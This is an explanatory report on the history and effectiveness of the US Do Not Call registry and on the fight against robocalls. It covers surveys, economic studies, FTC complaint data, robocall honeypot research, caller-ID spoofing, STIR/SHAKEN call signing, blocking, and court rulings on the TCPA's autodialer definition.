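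On September 23, a week before enforcement was due, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC had no authority to run the list. The industry had argued throughout that Congress had left the decision to the FCC in 1991, and that the FCC had decided against a national list. Two days after the ruling, Congress passed a law confirming the FTC's authority, by 412 to 8 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. A separate free-speech ruling delayed the FTC's enforcement until an appeals court put that ruling on hold on October 7.

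These votes came much faster than anything in the 1970s or 1980s. Congress was now defending a service that tens of millions of people had already signed up for. Baer's petition had asked for something similar 26 years earlier, on behalf of an unknown number of people.

### From opt-out to opt-in for recorded calls

Some consumer groups wanted to require permission for all sales calls, but the FCC rejected this in 2003 as too restrictive. Only recorded calls moved to a full opt-in rule, largely because an industry petition backfired.

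The FTC's limit on abandoned calls also ruled out campaigns made up entirely of recorded messages, because those calls never connect anyone to a salesperson. Voice-Mail Broadcasting Corporation asked the FTC to allow recorded sales calls to existing customers, provided the customers could opt out. In November 2004 the agency proposed to agree, and stopped enforcing the rule against such calls in the meantime. More than 13,000 consumers wrote in to object. In 2006 the FTC instead proposed to ban recorded sales calls unless the person called had agreed to them in writing.

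The FTC published the final rule in August 2008, and it took effect in two stages. From December 2008, a recorded sales call had to let people opt out immediately by pressing a key or speaking. From September 1, 2009, a company needed signed permission, which could be electronic, to play a recorded sales message, even to an existing customer. Health-care calls covered by federal privacy law were exempt. Fundraisers could still play recordings to a charity's members and past donors if the calls included the opt-out.

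Under the 1992 rules, people who wanted to avoid sales calls had to ask each company separately. The national list let them register once instead, and the 2008 rule required no action from people who wanted to avoid recorded sales calls. The 2008 rule also restored the 1991 act's consent requirement for recorded sales calls, which the FCC had loosened for calls to customers.

The industry's best argument was that companies have good reason not to annoy customers they want to keep. This is more persuasive for a salesperson's call than for a cheap recording. An instant opt-out would also have fixed the worst fault of the company lists, because the machine itself would have recorded the request. But the record of Voice-Mail Broadcasting, the company that had asked for the change, weakened the case. In February 2008 it received a $3 million penalty for abandoning more than 46 million calls, though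 most of the penalty was suspended because the company could not pay. About 11 million of the calls had gone to numbers on the Do Not Call list, and people who answered had no way to opt out.

The people who objected were self-selected, as in 1978, and some customers probably found recorded offers useful. Those customers could still sign up for the offers under the new rule. The FCC kept its own exemption for recorded calls to customers until it changed its rules in 2012, so companies outside the FTC's authority could make these calls for several more years.

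## Surveys, economic studies and complaint counts: whether the Do Not Call list worked

The FTC expected the list to cut unwanted sales calls to registered people by about 80%. It took the figure from Missouri, where officials had reported a fall of 70 to 80% after opening a state list, though only on anecdotal evidence. *Telemarketing* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that nobody could test the forecast directly because nobody had counted how many sales calls households received before enforcement began in October 2003. The FTC relied instead on two surveys from early 2004.

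### What registered people remembered

The polling company Harris Interactive surveyed 3,378 adults online in January 2004, and 57% said they had signed up for the Do Not Call list. According to American City & County's *Do Not Call Registry Is Working Finds Harris Poll*, 25% of those who had signed up said they had received no telemarketing calls since, and 53% said they were getting far fewer than before. Another 5% reported no change and 1% reported more.

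Customer Care Alliance, a group of consulting firms, telephoned 851 adults between February and April. Of those who had registered with the Do Not Call list, 87% reported fewer calls. On average, they recalled about 30 telemarketing calls a month before registering and 6 in the month before the interview, a fall of 80%. The FTC said this was "exactly what the FTC predicted when it defended the rule in court." It added that unregistered people were getting 22 calls a month.

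GAO doubted both surveys, especially Customer Care Alliance's. Harris drew its sample from a panel of computer users who had agreed to take polls, so its percentages may not hold for the whole country. Customer Care Alliance got answers from only 20% of the people it tried to reach, and those who answered were older and better off than the population. Its interviewers also read out a list of forbidden types of call that wrongly included calls from charities. More than 80% of the registered people had signed up over three months earlier, so they had to estimate how many calls they had received in an ordinary month of the previous year. GAO thought it unlikely that anyone could do this accurately.

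The industry's figures suggest that people overestimated how many calls they had been getting. The 16 billion answered calls a year that Miller and his colleagues estimated come to about 8 a month for each of the country's 166 million residential numbers. Even the Direct Marketing Association's 104 million attempted calls a day come to only 19 a month, assuming callers also worked weekends. People who got the most calls were probably the keenest to register, which would explain part of the gap. But if the true starting point was nearer 19 than 30, the drop to 6 was about two-thirds.

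The evidence that telemarketing calls fell is much stronger than the evidence of how much they fell. A Pew survey found that 85% of Americans were getting fewer calls and 20% were getting none (Kongshaug, *Do-Not-Call List a Success ... Even for Telemarketers*, ABC News, 2005). When Harris repeated its poll in January 2006, 61% of registered people reported far fewer calls and 7% reported the same number or more (BetaNews, *3 out of 4 Registered for Do-Not-Call*, 2006). The share who reported no calls had fallen from 25% to 18%.

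In that 2006 poll, 76% of adults said they were registered. Six months earlier, *Has the Do Not Call Registry Turned Out To Be a Survey* (Farbman 2005) had put 45% of landline numbers on the list. Either Harris's online panel was unrepresentative or many people wrongly believed they had registered.

People were also unsure what the list covered. In the first Harris poll, 68% of those who had signed up did not know whether pollsters could still call them. A follow-up by Customer Care Alliance in 2005 found that 51% of registered people were still getting calls they believed the list should block. Some of those calls were legal. By the end of 2004, the FCC had opened 99 investigations into possible violations and closed 54 because the calls were not legally actionable. Some people who complained had done business with the caller and did not realize that this allowed the call.

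How people respond to pollsters is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Pollsters were exempt from the list, so if registered people were getting fewer sales calls, they might have become more patient with surveys. Farbman, who worked for the survey firm Edison Research, described two attempts to check this. Researchers at Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania found that registered people were less likely than others to hang up without explanation, but researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention saw no clear effect on response rates. Farbman's own firm thought its work had become somewhat easier.

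### What happened to people who stayed off the list

Companies that could no longer call 50 million numbers might have called the remaining ones more often. Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png tested for this effect in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* (2015). An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Here, one person chose to register, and the cost fell on neighbors who had not registered.

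They did not have records of the calls, so they used the timing of enforcement. Anyone who registered by August 31, 2003, was off limits to sales callers from October 1. Later registrations took effect after three months. Through the summer, the list existed but companies could still call everybody. On October 1 the whole first group became off limits at once, on a date that did not depend on conditions in any local market. The first group was larger in some places than in others.

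A first wave of registrations that was 1% larger went with 3.1% more registrations after October 1. If people were signing up only because they disliked sales calls, or because their neighbors had signed up, that date should have made no particular difference to those who had not yet registered.

The effect is smaller than it sounds because the two percentages apply to very different totals. About 52 million numbers were on the list by the end of September 2003, and roughly 10 million more were added by the following June. If the relation held nationally, 520,000 extra early registrations would have been associated with about 310,000 extra later ones.

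Goh, Hui and Png think the cause was a change in who was left to call. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 households in a market would buy a product that earns the seller $20 a sale. The response rate is 2%, so the seller can afford up to 40 cents a call. Now suppose 400 households that would never buy join the list. The response rate among the other 600 is 3.3%, and the seller can afford 67 cents a call. Second attempts and weaker offers that used to lose money become profitable. If the seller keeps its staff and makes as many calls as before, each remaining household gets two-thirds more of them. Some of these people become annoyed and register too.

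The effect was stronger in larger markets and in markets where people differed more in education and race, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui teaches. This fits the explanation if tastes vary more in those markets, because the list would then separate likely buyers from other people more clearly.

The main rival explanation is news coverage. Newspapers covered the September court challenge heavily just before enforcement began, and *Newspaper Reports and Consumer Choice* (Goh, Hui and Png, 2011) found a robust link between newspaper reports about the list and the number of people signing up. To account for the later result, though, coverage would have to have prompted more registrations in places where many people had already registered. This is possible, since papers in those places may have run more stories. Goh, Hui and Png's earlier working paper, *Social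 Interaction, Observational Learning, and Privacy*, warned that people in one place often behave alike because they are responding to the same event, which is easy to mistake for influence on one another.

The paper's tests against such alternatives make its account the more likely one, but nobody measured calls to unregistered people before and after October 1. Customer Care Alliance asked only registered people how many calls they used to get. If the account is right, comparing the 6 calls a month that registered people got with the 22 that everyone else got exaggerates what the list achieved, because some of the 22 would be calls that companies had moved from registered to unregistered people.

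If so, the FTC was at least partly right to tell the industry that the list could save it money. *Marketers stand to benefit from curbs on cold calls* (Hui, 2014), written to persuade Hong Kong to set up a similar list, argued that the American one did not seem to have reduced purchases, since American direct-marketing sales rose from $1.7 trillion in 2003 to $2.05 trillion in 2012. This is weak support, because direct marketing includes mail and online advertising, and consumer prices rose by about 25% over those years while the sales rose by 21%. The argument about sorting is better than the sales figures, and it comes with a warning to companies that if they call people who are not on the list too often, those people will sign up as well.

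### Whether the list raised telephone bills

Two other researchers, Beard and Abernethy, asked whether households lost anything by not being called. They studied long-distance telephone service because companies competed largely by calling one another's customers with cheaper offers. About 30% of residential customers switched companies each year. MCI, a challenger to the established firms, signed up half a million customers for a new calling plan in eight weeks, most of them by telephone.

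The list could raise prices because fewer people would hear about cheaper plans, and companies would have less reason to keep their standard prices low if rivals could not easily win over their customers. The exemption for existing customers made this worse, since an established company could still call its own subscribers but a newcomer could not call them. Beard and Abernethy estimated that the average household would pay $19 to $39 more a year for long-distance calls.

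The paper reasonably describes its estimate as speculative, since it comes from a simulation that combines FCC statistics with assumptions about how far competition would weaken. Some of the supporting evidence came from MCI's parent company, Worldcom, which was arguing against the rule at the time. Worldcom said that MCI's share of local markets was 60% greater in states without a do-not-call list, but those states may have differed in other ways. The paper acknowledges that the effect would be small if mail or television advertising could do the same job as a telephone call, but describes that as doubtful. Any such cost was probably short-lived, because within a few years cellphone plans had made separate long-distance charges unimportant to many households.

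Even taken at face value, the estimate may be a fair price, one that many people would probably pay to avoid calls during dinner. If registered households avoided 24 calls a month, as the Customer Care survey suggests, $19 to $39 a year works out to 7 to 14 cents per call avoided. With the lower starting point of 19 calls a month, the figure is 12 to 25 cents.

The best evidence against this is that most people did not pay to join state lists that charged a fee. Arizona charged $5, and 1% of those eligible had joined by the summer of 2002. Oregon charged $6.50, and about 3.4% joined. But few people may have known about these lists, and the lists may have done little to stop calls from other states. People may also refuse on principle to pay to be left alone. The estimate covers only one industry, and nobody seems to have produced a similar one for the others.

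### What people complained about

The FTC also collected complaints from the start. It received 150,409 in the last three months of 2003, and they included about 55,000 different company names (FTC 2004). Fewer than 45 companies drew more than 100 complaints each. By December 11, 2004, the total was 675,337.

Deborah Majoras, who then chaired the FTC, told GAO that these complaints equaled 1% of the numbers on the list and suggested that compliance was high. GAO replied that people might not have bothered to complain. The survey figures give some idea of how many calls went unreported. If 62 million registered numbers each got 6 calls a month, people received about 4.5 billion telemarketing calls a year and reported about one in 8,000. Many of those calls were legal, so this is not the share of violations that people reported, but it does show that people can get many calls and still file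 few complaints.

The FTC began reporting robocall complaints separately in 2009. The figures below are monthly averages from its latest report to Congress, except the 2021 figure, which comes from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

| Period | Robocall complaints a month |
|---|---|
| October to December 2009 | 63,000 |
| Fiscal 2017 | 375,000 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 286,000 |
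| Fiscal 2024 | 92,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 133,000 |

The series starts in October, the first month of the federal fiscal year and a month after the FTC's ban on unapproved recorded sales calls took full effect, so the whole sixfold rise in complaints came under the stricter rule. The main reasons for the rise are cheap internet calling and faked caller numbers. The list kept growing over the same years, to 258,515,050 numbers in September 2025.

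Robocall complaints are a poor test of the Do Not Call list, because nearly all recorded sales calls without written permission are illegal whether or not the number is on the list, and the FTC accepts complaints about them from anyone. Complaints about live callers are closer to a count of violations of the list, because the FTC first checks that the complainant's number is registered. There were 1,100,066 such complaints in fiscal 2021 and 802,144 in fiscal 2025.

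In fiscal 2025, people filed about one complaint about live salespeople for every 320 registered numbers. In 2004, they were filing complaints of all kinds at a rate of about one a year for every 107 registered numbers, so the rate for live salespeople is now no more than a third of the early rate for all complaints. This comparison makes the current rate look somewhat lower than it should, because the list now contains disconnected numbers, which the FTC removes only after someone else has taken them over.

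### How few calls people report

Complaint counts can be compared with estimates of the number of robocalls. The best-known estimates come from YouMail, which offers a robocall-blocking app and calculates national totals from the calls its users receive. Its users may get more robocalls than average, since they sought out a way to block them, and the company benefits when people worry about robocalls. A bias that stayed the same from year to year would distort the totals more than the trend.

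YouMail counts by calendar year, so matching its figures to the FTC's takes a few steps:

1. Americans received 43.7 billion robocalls from January to October 2024, including almost 4.9 billion in October, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall Research Sees Decline for 2024, Despite October Increase* (2024).
2. The total for the whole of 2024 was 52.8 billion, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. That leaves 9.1 billion for November and December, and 14 billion for the last quarter.
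3. The first nine months of 2025 added 40.8 billion, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025). Fiscal 2025 therefore had about 54.8 billion robocalls.
4. The FTC received 1,601,611 robocall complaints in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 34,000 calls.

YouMail's totals include recorded calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. In July 2026, 49% of the calls were telemarketing or suspected scams, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). If the share was about the same in fiscal 2025, people reported one unwanted robocall in 17,000.

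The share of robocalls that people report has also changed a great deal. YouMail's yearly robocall totals stayed between about 50 and 55 billion from 2021 to 2025, but people reported roughly one call in 15,000 in fiscal 2021, one in 48,000 in fiscal 2024 and one in 34,000 in fiscal 2025. In the first nine months of 2025, robocalls were up about 5% on the year before, while complaints for the fiscal year rose 46%. YouMail's monthly totals fell by 18% between April and September 2025, but complaints trended upward within the fiscal year, according to TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025*.

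So it is a mistake to read the complaint series as a count of calls. The FTC made this mistake when it released the 2025 figures. It announced that unwanted calls were about 48% lower than in fiscal 2021, but the 48% drop was in complaints, which fell from 5.0 million to 2.6 million. The Data Book warns that its figures are based on unverified complaints, not a survey.

A falling complaint count could mean fewer calls. YouMail's estimates give little support to this for 2021 to 2024, although the mix may have shifted from scams toward reminders. It could also mean that blocking had improved, so fewer calls reached anyone. All the major telephone companies now offer blocking or filtering. Since August 2017 the FTC has published the phone numbers people report each day so that blocking companies can use them, and complaints began to fall soon afterward. YouMail's figures might not show this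 improvement because they count calls to its users whether or not anyone answers.

Or people may have given up on complaining. Someone who gets several robocalls a day from false numbers, and has seen nothing come of earlier reports, has little reason to file another. But between fiscal 2021 and 2025, robocall complaints fell 53% and live-caller complaints 27%, which suggests that weariness isn't the only cause. Weariness should have reduced both by similar amounts, whereas blocking and lawsuits against the companies that carry robocalls would mostly affect robocalls. The rebound in 2025 is also evidence against this explanation, since people who have stopped complaining don't usually start again within a year. None of this is conclusive, and a good annual survey would settle more than the complaint figures can.

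Robocall counts for 2026 are mixed. YouMail counted 48.7 billion robocalls in the twelve months to July 2026, fewer than in any recent calendar year. But July's 4.35 billion was the highest monthly figure in a year and more than 15% above the low point of October 2025. In the autumn the Detroit radio station WJR reported that unwanted calls were declining, under the headline *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), and both descriptions are defensible.

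State officials have used a different figure for 2025, almost 30 billion calls and texts from scammers. Megaw (2026) reported it in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, when attorneys general from all 50 states were pressing the FCC for stricter rules. The figure includes texts and leaves out legal calls, so it can't be compared directly with YouMail's total.

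### Who obeyed the list

The FTC wrote in its first annual report that the list was "by virtually every available measure, an effective consumer protection initiative." Twenty years later, Americans were getting about a billion robocalls a week. Separating lawful callers from unlawful ones makes these two facts easier to reconcile.

In 2003 most sales calls came from identifiable companies with offices and a business to protect. Obeying the list was cheap for them, since a year's access to the whole list cost less than the maximum fine for a single illegal call. By June 2004 about 7,100 companies had paid for access. The surveys, the thin spread of complaints across companies and the FCC's many closed investigations are all consistent with most of these businesses having complied.

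A caller who intends to commit fraud has no reason to buy the list and may ignore it, as KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* reported in October 2026. Once lawful sellers had stopped calling registered numbers, an unexpected sales call to one of those numbers was more likely to come from an exempt organization or a lawbreaker. That helps explain how the list could succeed at first and later seem useless to people who had been on it all along.

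The number of companies that pay for access has fallen too, to 1,834 in fiscal 2025. The FTC doesn't explain this. Many sellers have probably moved from cold calling to other kinds of marketing, though some may have stopped checking the list.

Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test, reported in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*. They invented 105 health insurance shoppers, gave each a new telephone number, and entered each shopper's details on a different website that collects such details and sells them to insurers and brokers. The numbers had received fewer than 15 calls in total in the previous 30 days. In the next 60 days they received 6,819, including 593 to one number.

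The researchers repeated the exercise with 105 new shoppers. After three days they randomly divided the shoppers into three groups. For one group they telephoned the websites' opt-out lines and put the numbers on the Do Not Call list. For another they unsubscribed by email, and they left the third alone. Both kinds of opt-out reduced contact by a statistically significant amount over the next 60 days, and the telephone method worked faster, but neither stopped the calls.

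The design can't separate the effect of the list from that of the opt-out calls. The invented shoppers had ticked a box agreeing to be called, which permits calls that the list would otherwise forbid. This makes the test harder than one using ordinary cold calls, but it is realistic because many people fill in such forms. When a caller stopped, others often replaced it, calling from new numbers.

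## Measurements on the telephone network: robocalls after the list

Callers who ignored the Do Not Call list could also place calls far more cheaply than sellers could in 2003. Internet calling, or VoIP (Voice over Internet Protocol), sends speech as data. A caller needs only software and an account with a company that connects internet calls to the telephone network. The caller can be in any country, and unanswered calls cost nothing.

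Lower telephone charges let a dialer break even with far fewer sales per call. A recorded-message dialer that cost 0.4 cents a call, plus an assumed ten cents in telephone charges, needed one sale in about 190 calls to break even at a profit of $20 a sale. If the telephone charge falls to half a cent (also an assumption), one sale in about 2,200 calls is enough.

### How a call shows a false number

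More than 7,300 telephone companies now operate in the United States, according to *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025). A call often passes through several of them. The caller's company supplies the number that the recipient sees, and the others pass it on without checking it. The signalling system on older equipment dates from the 1970s, when engineers assumed that only trusted telephone companies would use it. The later internet system has no built-in check either.

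Spoofing, which means showing a false number, is easy. The caller signs up with a company that lets customers enter any number they like. Many companies allow this because a business may want every call from its staff to show its main line. Some spoofers copy the area code and next three digits of the number they are dialing, so that the call looks local. Other robocallers rent a large pool of real numbers and keep changing them instead of spoofing, which looks the same to the person who answers.

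False numbers also slow down investigators. Each company's records show only which company handed it the call, so investigators have to work backward one company at a time, a process called traceback. In 2020 a single traceback could take dozens of hours. The FCC now requires companies to answer traceback requests within 24 hours, and an industry group makes more than 300 requests a month.

### What unused numbers record

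To build a honeypot, researchers get a block of unused numbers from a telephone company and connect them to a computer. The computer logs the time of each call, the number dialed and the number shown as the caller's. It can reject the call, or answer, play a greeting and record what follows. Nobody has given these numbers out, so almost every call is unsolicited. Software can group near-identical recordings into campaigns, which lets researchers follow a caller who keeps changing numbers.

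*Who's Calling?* (Prasad, Bouma-Sims et al., 2020) reports the first large American study of this kind, which North Carolina State University researchers ran on a honeypot of up to 66,606 phone numbers over 11 months from February 2019. The honeypot received 1,481,201 calls, or about one per number every eight days, and the weekly volume hardly changed. Most of the numbers had no history of abuse, and three-quarters of those still received at least one call. In 976 calls, the caller ID showed one of the honeypot's own numbers. The honeypot never placed a call, so all 976 must have been spoofed.

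The team also tested the common advice never to answer an unknown number. They left calls to 3,000 numbers unanswered for six weeks, then answered every call for the next six. The average fell from 0.103 calls a day to 0.094, which could be chance. There was no comparison group, so a seasonal change could have hidden an effect, though flat call volume elsewhere in the honeypot makes a large seasonal change unlikely.

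The same laboratory then studied what robocallers say. Prasad, Dunlap and colleagues, in *Diving into Robocall Content with SnorCall* (2023), transcribed 232,723 robocalls that 5,949 numbers received between January 2020 and November 2021. They sorted the calls into 26,791 campaigns and used software to label some of the topics. About 26% of the calls were about financial matters such as student loan forgiveness, and 11% offered to improve a business's listing on Google or a similar service. Political calls made up 5%, and fake technical support nearly 4%. The median sum mentioned in a technical-support call was about $400.

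The topic shares are approximate. In a test on 300 transcripts, the software found every business-listing call, but 36% of the transcripts it gave that label were about something else. It is more certain that about half of all robocalls gave a number to call back, and that one in six offered no other way to respond. A robocaller has to control that number, so it is a better lead for investigators than the caller ID number. But investigators have to act quickly, because the median callback number was in use for only eight days.

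#### The international comparison

Both of those studies covered only American numbers. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, used more than 100,000 numbers in 65 countries and released 8.7 million call records from June 2025 to February 2026. They work for Infobip, which sells communications services to businesses, and Infobip supplied the numbers.

The honeypot received about 693 calls per available American number and about 4 per available number elsewhere, a ratio of 163 to 1. That ratio is probably too high. About 12,000 American numbers were available on a typical day, yet 240,163 different American numbers received calls, so the available numbers must have changed constantly. A number that a customer has just given up may still get calls meant for that customer. Dividing by every American number that received a call gives 35 calls each, still about eight times the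 figure for other countries. That ratio is too low, because many of those numbers can have been in the honeypot only briefly. The true ratio is somewhere between the two, so Americans get far more of these calls than people elsewhere.

The American rate, 2.7 calls a day per available number, is also more than 20 times what the university team measured in 2019. Calls are unlikely to have grown that much. The university team noticed that some callers redial immediately when a number rejects them, and removed those repeats. Altwlkany and colleagues rejected most of their calls and do not describe removing repeats.

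About 90% of the calls showed a number from the same country as the person called. Only 119 of 573,823 caller numbers appeared in both American and foreign records, so the callers seem to run separate operations for the two markets, or at least to use separate numbers. The most common American scripts promised benefits or grants, or concerned Google business listings. In other countries, they were mostly about loans and debts.

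For part of the study, the honeypot answered calls with a warning that it was recording. Calls then dropped sharply, sometimes to a tenth of the earlier volume. The researchers suspect that callers' software detected a machine and stopped calling those numbers. The warning also began "You have dialed a number that is not in service," which is reason enough to take a number off a calling list. The drop is consistent with the 2020 experiment, where the honeypot only said "Hello."

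#### What a honeypot misses

Honeypots miss calls that people attract through ordinary activities such as shopping for insurance. The 105 invented insurance shoppers in the study of lead-selling websites received about one call a day per number, roughly nine times the rate in the university's honeypot. Honeypots also can't record calls that telephone companies block before they arrive, and a single honeypot may miss most campaigns. When the university team compared its honeypot with a commercial one in 2024, only 3% of the caller numbers in the commercial honeypot also appeared in the university's.

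Many callers also hang up on a honeypot. In the 2020 study, 63% of recordings had too little sound to analyze, and nearly half of the calls lasted less than a second. Some callers are probably checking which numbers work, and others wait for a human voice before they start. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) describes a caller who asks for the business owner and hangs up after six seconds of silence. The commercial honeypot played prompts that kept such callers talking. It received almost three times as many calls as the university's honeypot and collected more than nine times as many callback numbers. The researchers expect generative AI to make robocalls that respond to the listener more common, so silent honeypots will probably record less of what callers say.

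### How STIR/SHAKEN works

After a 2019 law, the TRACED Act, the FCC ordered telephone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing calls. The deadline was June 30, 2021, for large companies and up to two years later for most small ones. The standards work like this:

1. **The caller's company checks the number.** It looks at whether it knows the customer and whether the customer has a right to the number.
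2. **It signs the call.** The signature covers the call's details and carries a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and confirms the customer's right to the number. A B means that it knows the customer but can't confirm the number. A C means only that the call entered the network through this company.
3. **It sends the signature along with the call.** The signature travels in the message that sets up the call, through every company on the route.
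4. **The receiving company checks it.** Approved authorities issue each company a digital certificate. The receiving company uses it to confirm who signed the call and that nobody has changed the details since. It can then use the grade when it decides whether to connect, label or block the call.

The signature verifies the number but not the caller's honesty, so a scammer who rents a real number in the ordinary way can properly receive an A-level attestation.

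The signature often fails to arrive. Older telephone equipment has no place for it in its messages, so it is lost when a company converts an internet call for an older line, and converting the call back does not restore it. Some companies also end a call at the edge of their network and start a new one, for billing or routing, which often removes the signature. If nine in ten companies could pass a signature on, and each call went through four of them, about a third of signatures would still be lost.

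The FCC can't order foreign telephone companies to sign their calls. The American company that lets a foreign call in usually knows neither the caller nor whether the number is genuine, so the highest rating it can honestly give is a C. Canada and France have also made the system compulsory, and China has adopted its own standard, but most countries have no such system.

In July 2021 the standards bodies approved a workaround for older lines. Before the signature disappears, a company copies it to a shared database, and the receiving company looks it up using the caller's and recipient's numbers. Adoption was still at an early stage in 2025. Adei and colleagues object that this system sends an unencrypted record of who called whom to every database operator in the country. They designed a rival system and so have a reason to stress this one's faults, but their objection follows directly from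 how the databases work.

### Whether signatures reduced robocalls

Researchers who have studied STIR/SHAKEN are mostly disappointed. Adei and colleagues write that it "has not achieved its goals," and Altwlkany and colleagues write that such measures "have, frankly, not been effective." The main evidence is a 2024 study by Prasad and colleagues. The share of calls to the university's honeypot that carried a signature rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. Robocallers had adapted to the system, and in 2024 about half of all the calls had an A, its highest grade.

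Another result in the same study looks better for the regulators. The honeypot received about 6.8 million calls in the 31 months before November 2021 (220,000 a month) and about 3.2 million in the 31 months after (105,000 a month). This fall of about half is at the top of the researchers' own estimate of 25 to 50%, but they could not attribute it to any single cause. Congress had raised penalties, and the government was also pursuing companies that let illegal calls into the country. YouMail's estimates for the whole country stayed roughly level after 2021, so the honeypot's decline may reflect a shift away from dialing at random and toward lists of known numbers.

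More narrowly, the FTC told Congress that the system "has made spoofing more difficult" and is critical for tracing and blocking calls. It gave no figures for spoofing before and after, but the claim fits the honeypot data. If false numbers become harder to use, callers will rent real ones, and more of their calls will carry an A. The honeypot data can't show how often this happened or how often a careless company gave an A without checking.

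In both cases, the signature identifies the company that let the call onto the network, so investigators can go straight to that company. This is the best argument for STIR/SHAKEN, and it holds even if the number of robocalls doesn't fall. It works only if the signature stays attached to the call until it arrives. Older equipment can drop the signature, so the FCC proposed in April 2025 to require a solution for that equipment.

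Some evidence suggests that pressure on those companies works. The FTC brought 31 actions against companies that let illegal foreign calls into the American network. Prasad and colleagues matched the recordings in those cases to their honeypot and found that about 99% of the campaigns had stopped afterward. These campaigns made up 5.5% of the calls that the researchers had sorted into campaigns. Many campaigns end on their own, and the study did not compare these with similar ones that the FTC had not acted against, so the actions explain only part of the result. On average, the investigation came 387 days after the honeypot first recorded the campaign.

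### Blocking calls by number

While the standards were still in development, the FTC offered a $50,000 prize for a way to block robocalls. It received 798 entries and named three winners in April 2013. One of them, Nomorobo, was on sale that October. It has since reported blocking nearly 4.1 billion calls, about as many robocalls as Americans now receive in a month.

Products like this mostly compare the caller's number with a list of known offenders. The FTC's daily complaint data feed such lists, and several blocking companies told the agency that the data helped. Prasad and colleagues estimated the most that lists from different sources could achieve in 2024:

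| Source of the list | Where the calls arrived | Most it could block |
|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints | University honeypot | 21% |
| FTC complaints | Commercial honeypot | 12% |
| Commercial honeypot | University honeypot | 16% |
| University honeypot | Commercial honeypot | 10% |
| University honeypot | University honeypot | 43% |
| Commercial honeypot | Commercial honeypot | 55% |

The figures for FTC complaints are calculated as if someone had reported the number before it called the honeypot, but complaints usually came later, so the real effect would be smaller. A list works fairly well for the phones it was built from but poorly for others, because callers change numbers often. A large telephone company or app might do better than these honeypots because it draws on millions of customers, but its data are private.

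The FCC has also let telephone companies block numbers that cannot be genuine, such as unassigned ones. In the 2020 study, Prasad and colleagues found that only 3.2% of calls came from such numbers. Companies along the route may already have blocked some of these calls, which would make the figure too low. In February 2025 the FCC required every company on a call's route to block numbers on a list of such numbers. The gain is likely to be modest because so many robocallers now use real numbers.

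None of these studies measured how many lawful calls blocking stops. A honeypot can't measure this, because nobody uses its numbers to receive calls they want. In the university's honeypot, 481 callback numbers stayed in use for more than a year, and the researchers found that such numbers often belonged to lawful callers such as schools, pharmacies and ordinary telemarketers. This is worrying because callers who keep the same number are the easiest to block. Signatures are an unreliable guide too. Problems in the early years left many legitimate calls without a valid one, so a company that blocked every unsigned call would have blocked some calls from its customers' friends and doctors.

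### Screening by the phone itself

Screening avoids the problem of changing numbers by questioning the caller. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (Pandit, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype app that answers calls from unknown numbers without ringing the phone. It asks whom the caller wants to speak to. If the caller gives the right name, the phone rings and shows a transcript. Otherwise the app asks again and listens for whether the caller keeps talking over the question, because a recording keeps playing but a person usually stops. After a set time the app hangs up and saves a recording of the call for the owner.

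The app caught all 8,000 recorded robocalls in a test. The recordings came from a honeypot, so they probably included few callers who wait for an answer. A later system, RoboHalt, held a conversation with callers and reached 88.7% accuracy across several kinds of robocall, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. That figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes involved lawful callers.

In 2020, Google's Call Screen still rang the phone and let the owner choose whether to screen the call. Apple added screening to iPhones in September 2025. Once the owner turns it on, the phone asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before it rings. A delivery driver can answer these questions more easily than the prototype's question, but so can a robocaller with a plausible story.

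Pandit and colleagues expected their app to stop callers that used conversational AI, which were rare at the time. They reasoned that even if the app mistook such a caller for a person, a mass caller wouldn't know whose phone it was ringing. An AI agent that looks up each person before it calls would know that person's name.

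## Court and enforcement records: definitions, penalties and free speech

Callers change their equipment as well as their numbers, so a law that describes a particular machine can miss its replacement. The TCPA bars anyone from using an autodialer to call a cellphone without consent, except in an emergency. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator," and to dial them.

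A generator of this kind produces telephone numbers at random or in sequence, as many dialers did in 1991. By 2003, though, sales companies mostly worked from lists of real people, and a predictive dialer that loads its numbers from a customer database does not need to generate any.

### How the definition aged

Whether the act covered list-dialing software depended on which verbs the phrase about a generator modifies. If it modifies only "produce," any equipment that can store and dial numbers is an autodialer. If it also modifies "store," such software is covered only if a generator was used in storing or producing the numbers.

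In 2003 the FCC decided that the rule covered predictive dialers. It reasoned that these machines still dialed without a person, and that callers should not escape the rule by switching to lists of numbers. In 2015 it also counted equipment that could work as an autodialer only after someone added new software. A federal appeals court in Washington threw out that reading in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), because it could have made any smartphone an autodialer.

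Other appeals courts then split. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a machine counted as an autodialer if it stored numbers and dialed them automatically, and the Second and Sixth Circuits agreed. The Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits required a number generator, so for a while the same software could be illegal in Los Angeles and legal in Chicago.

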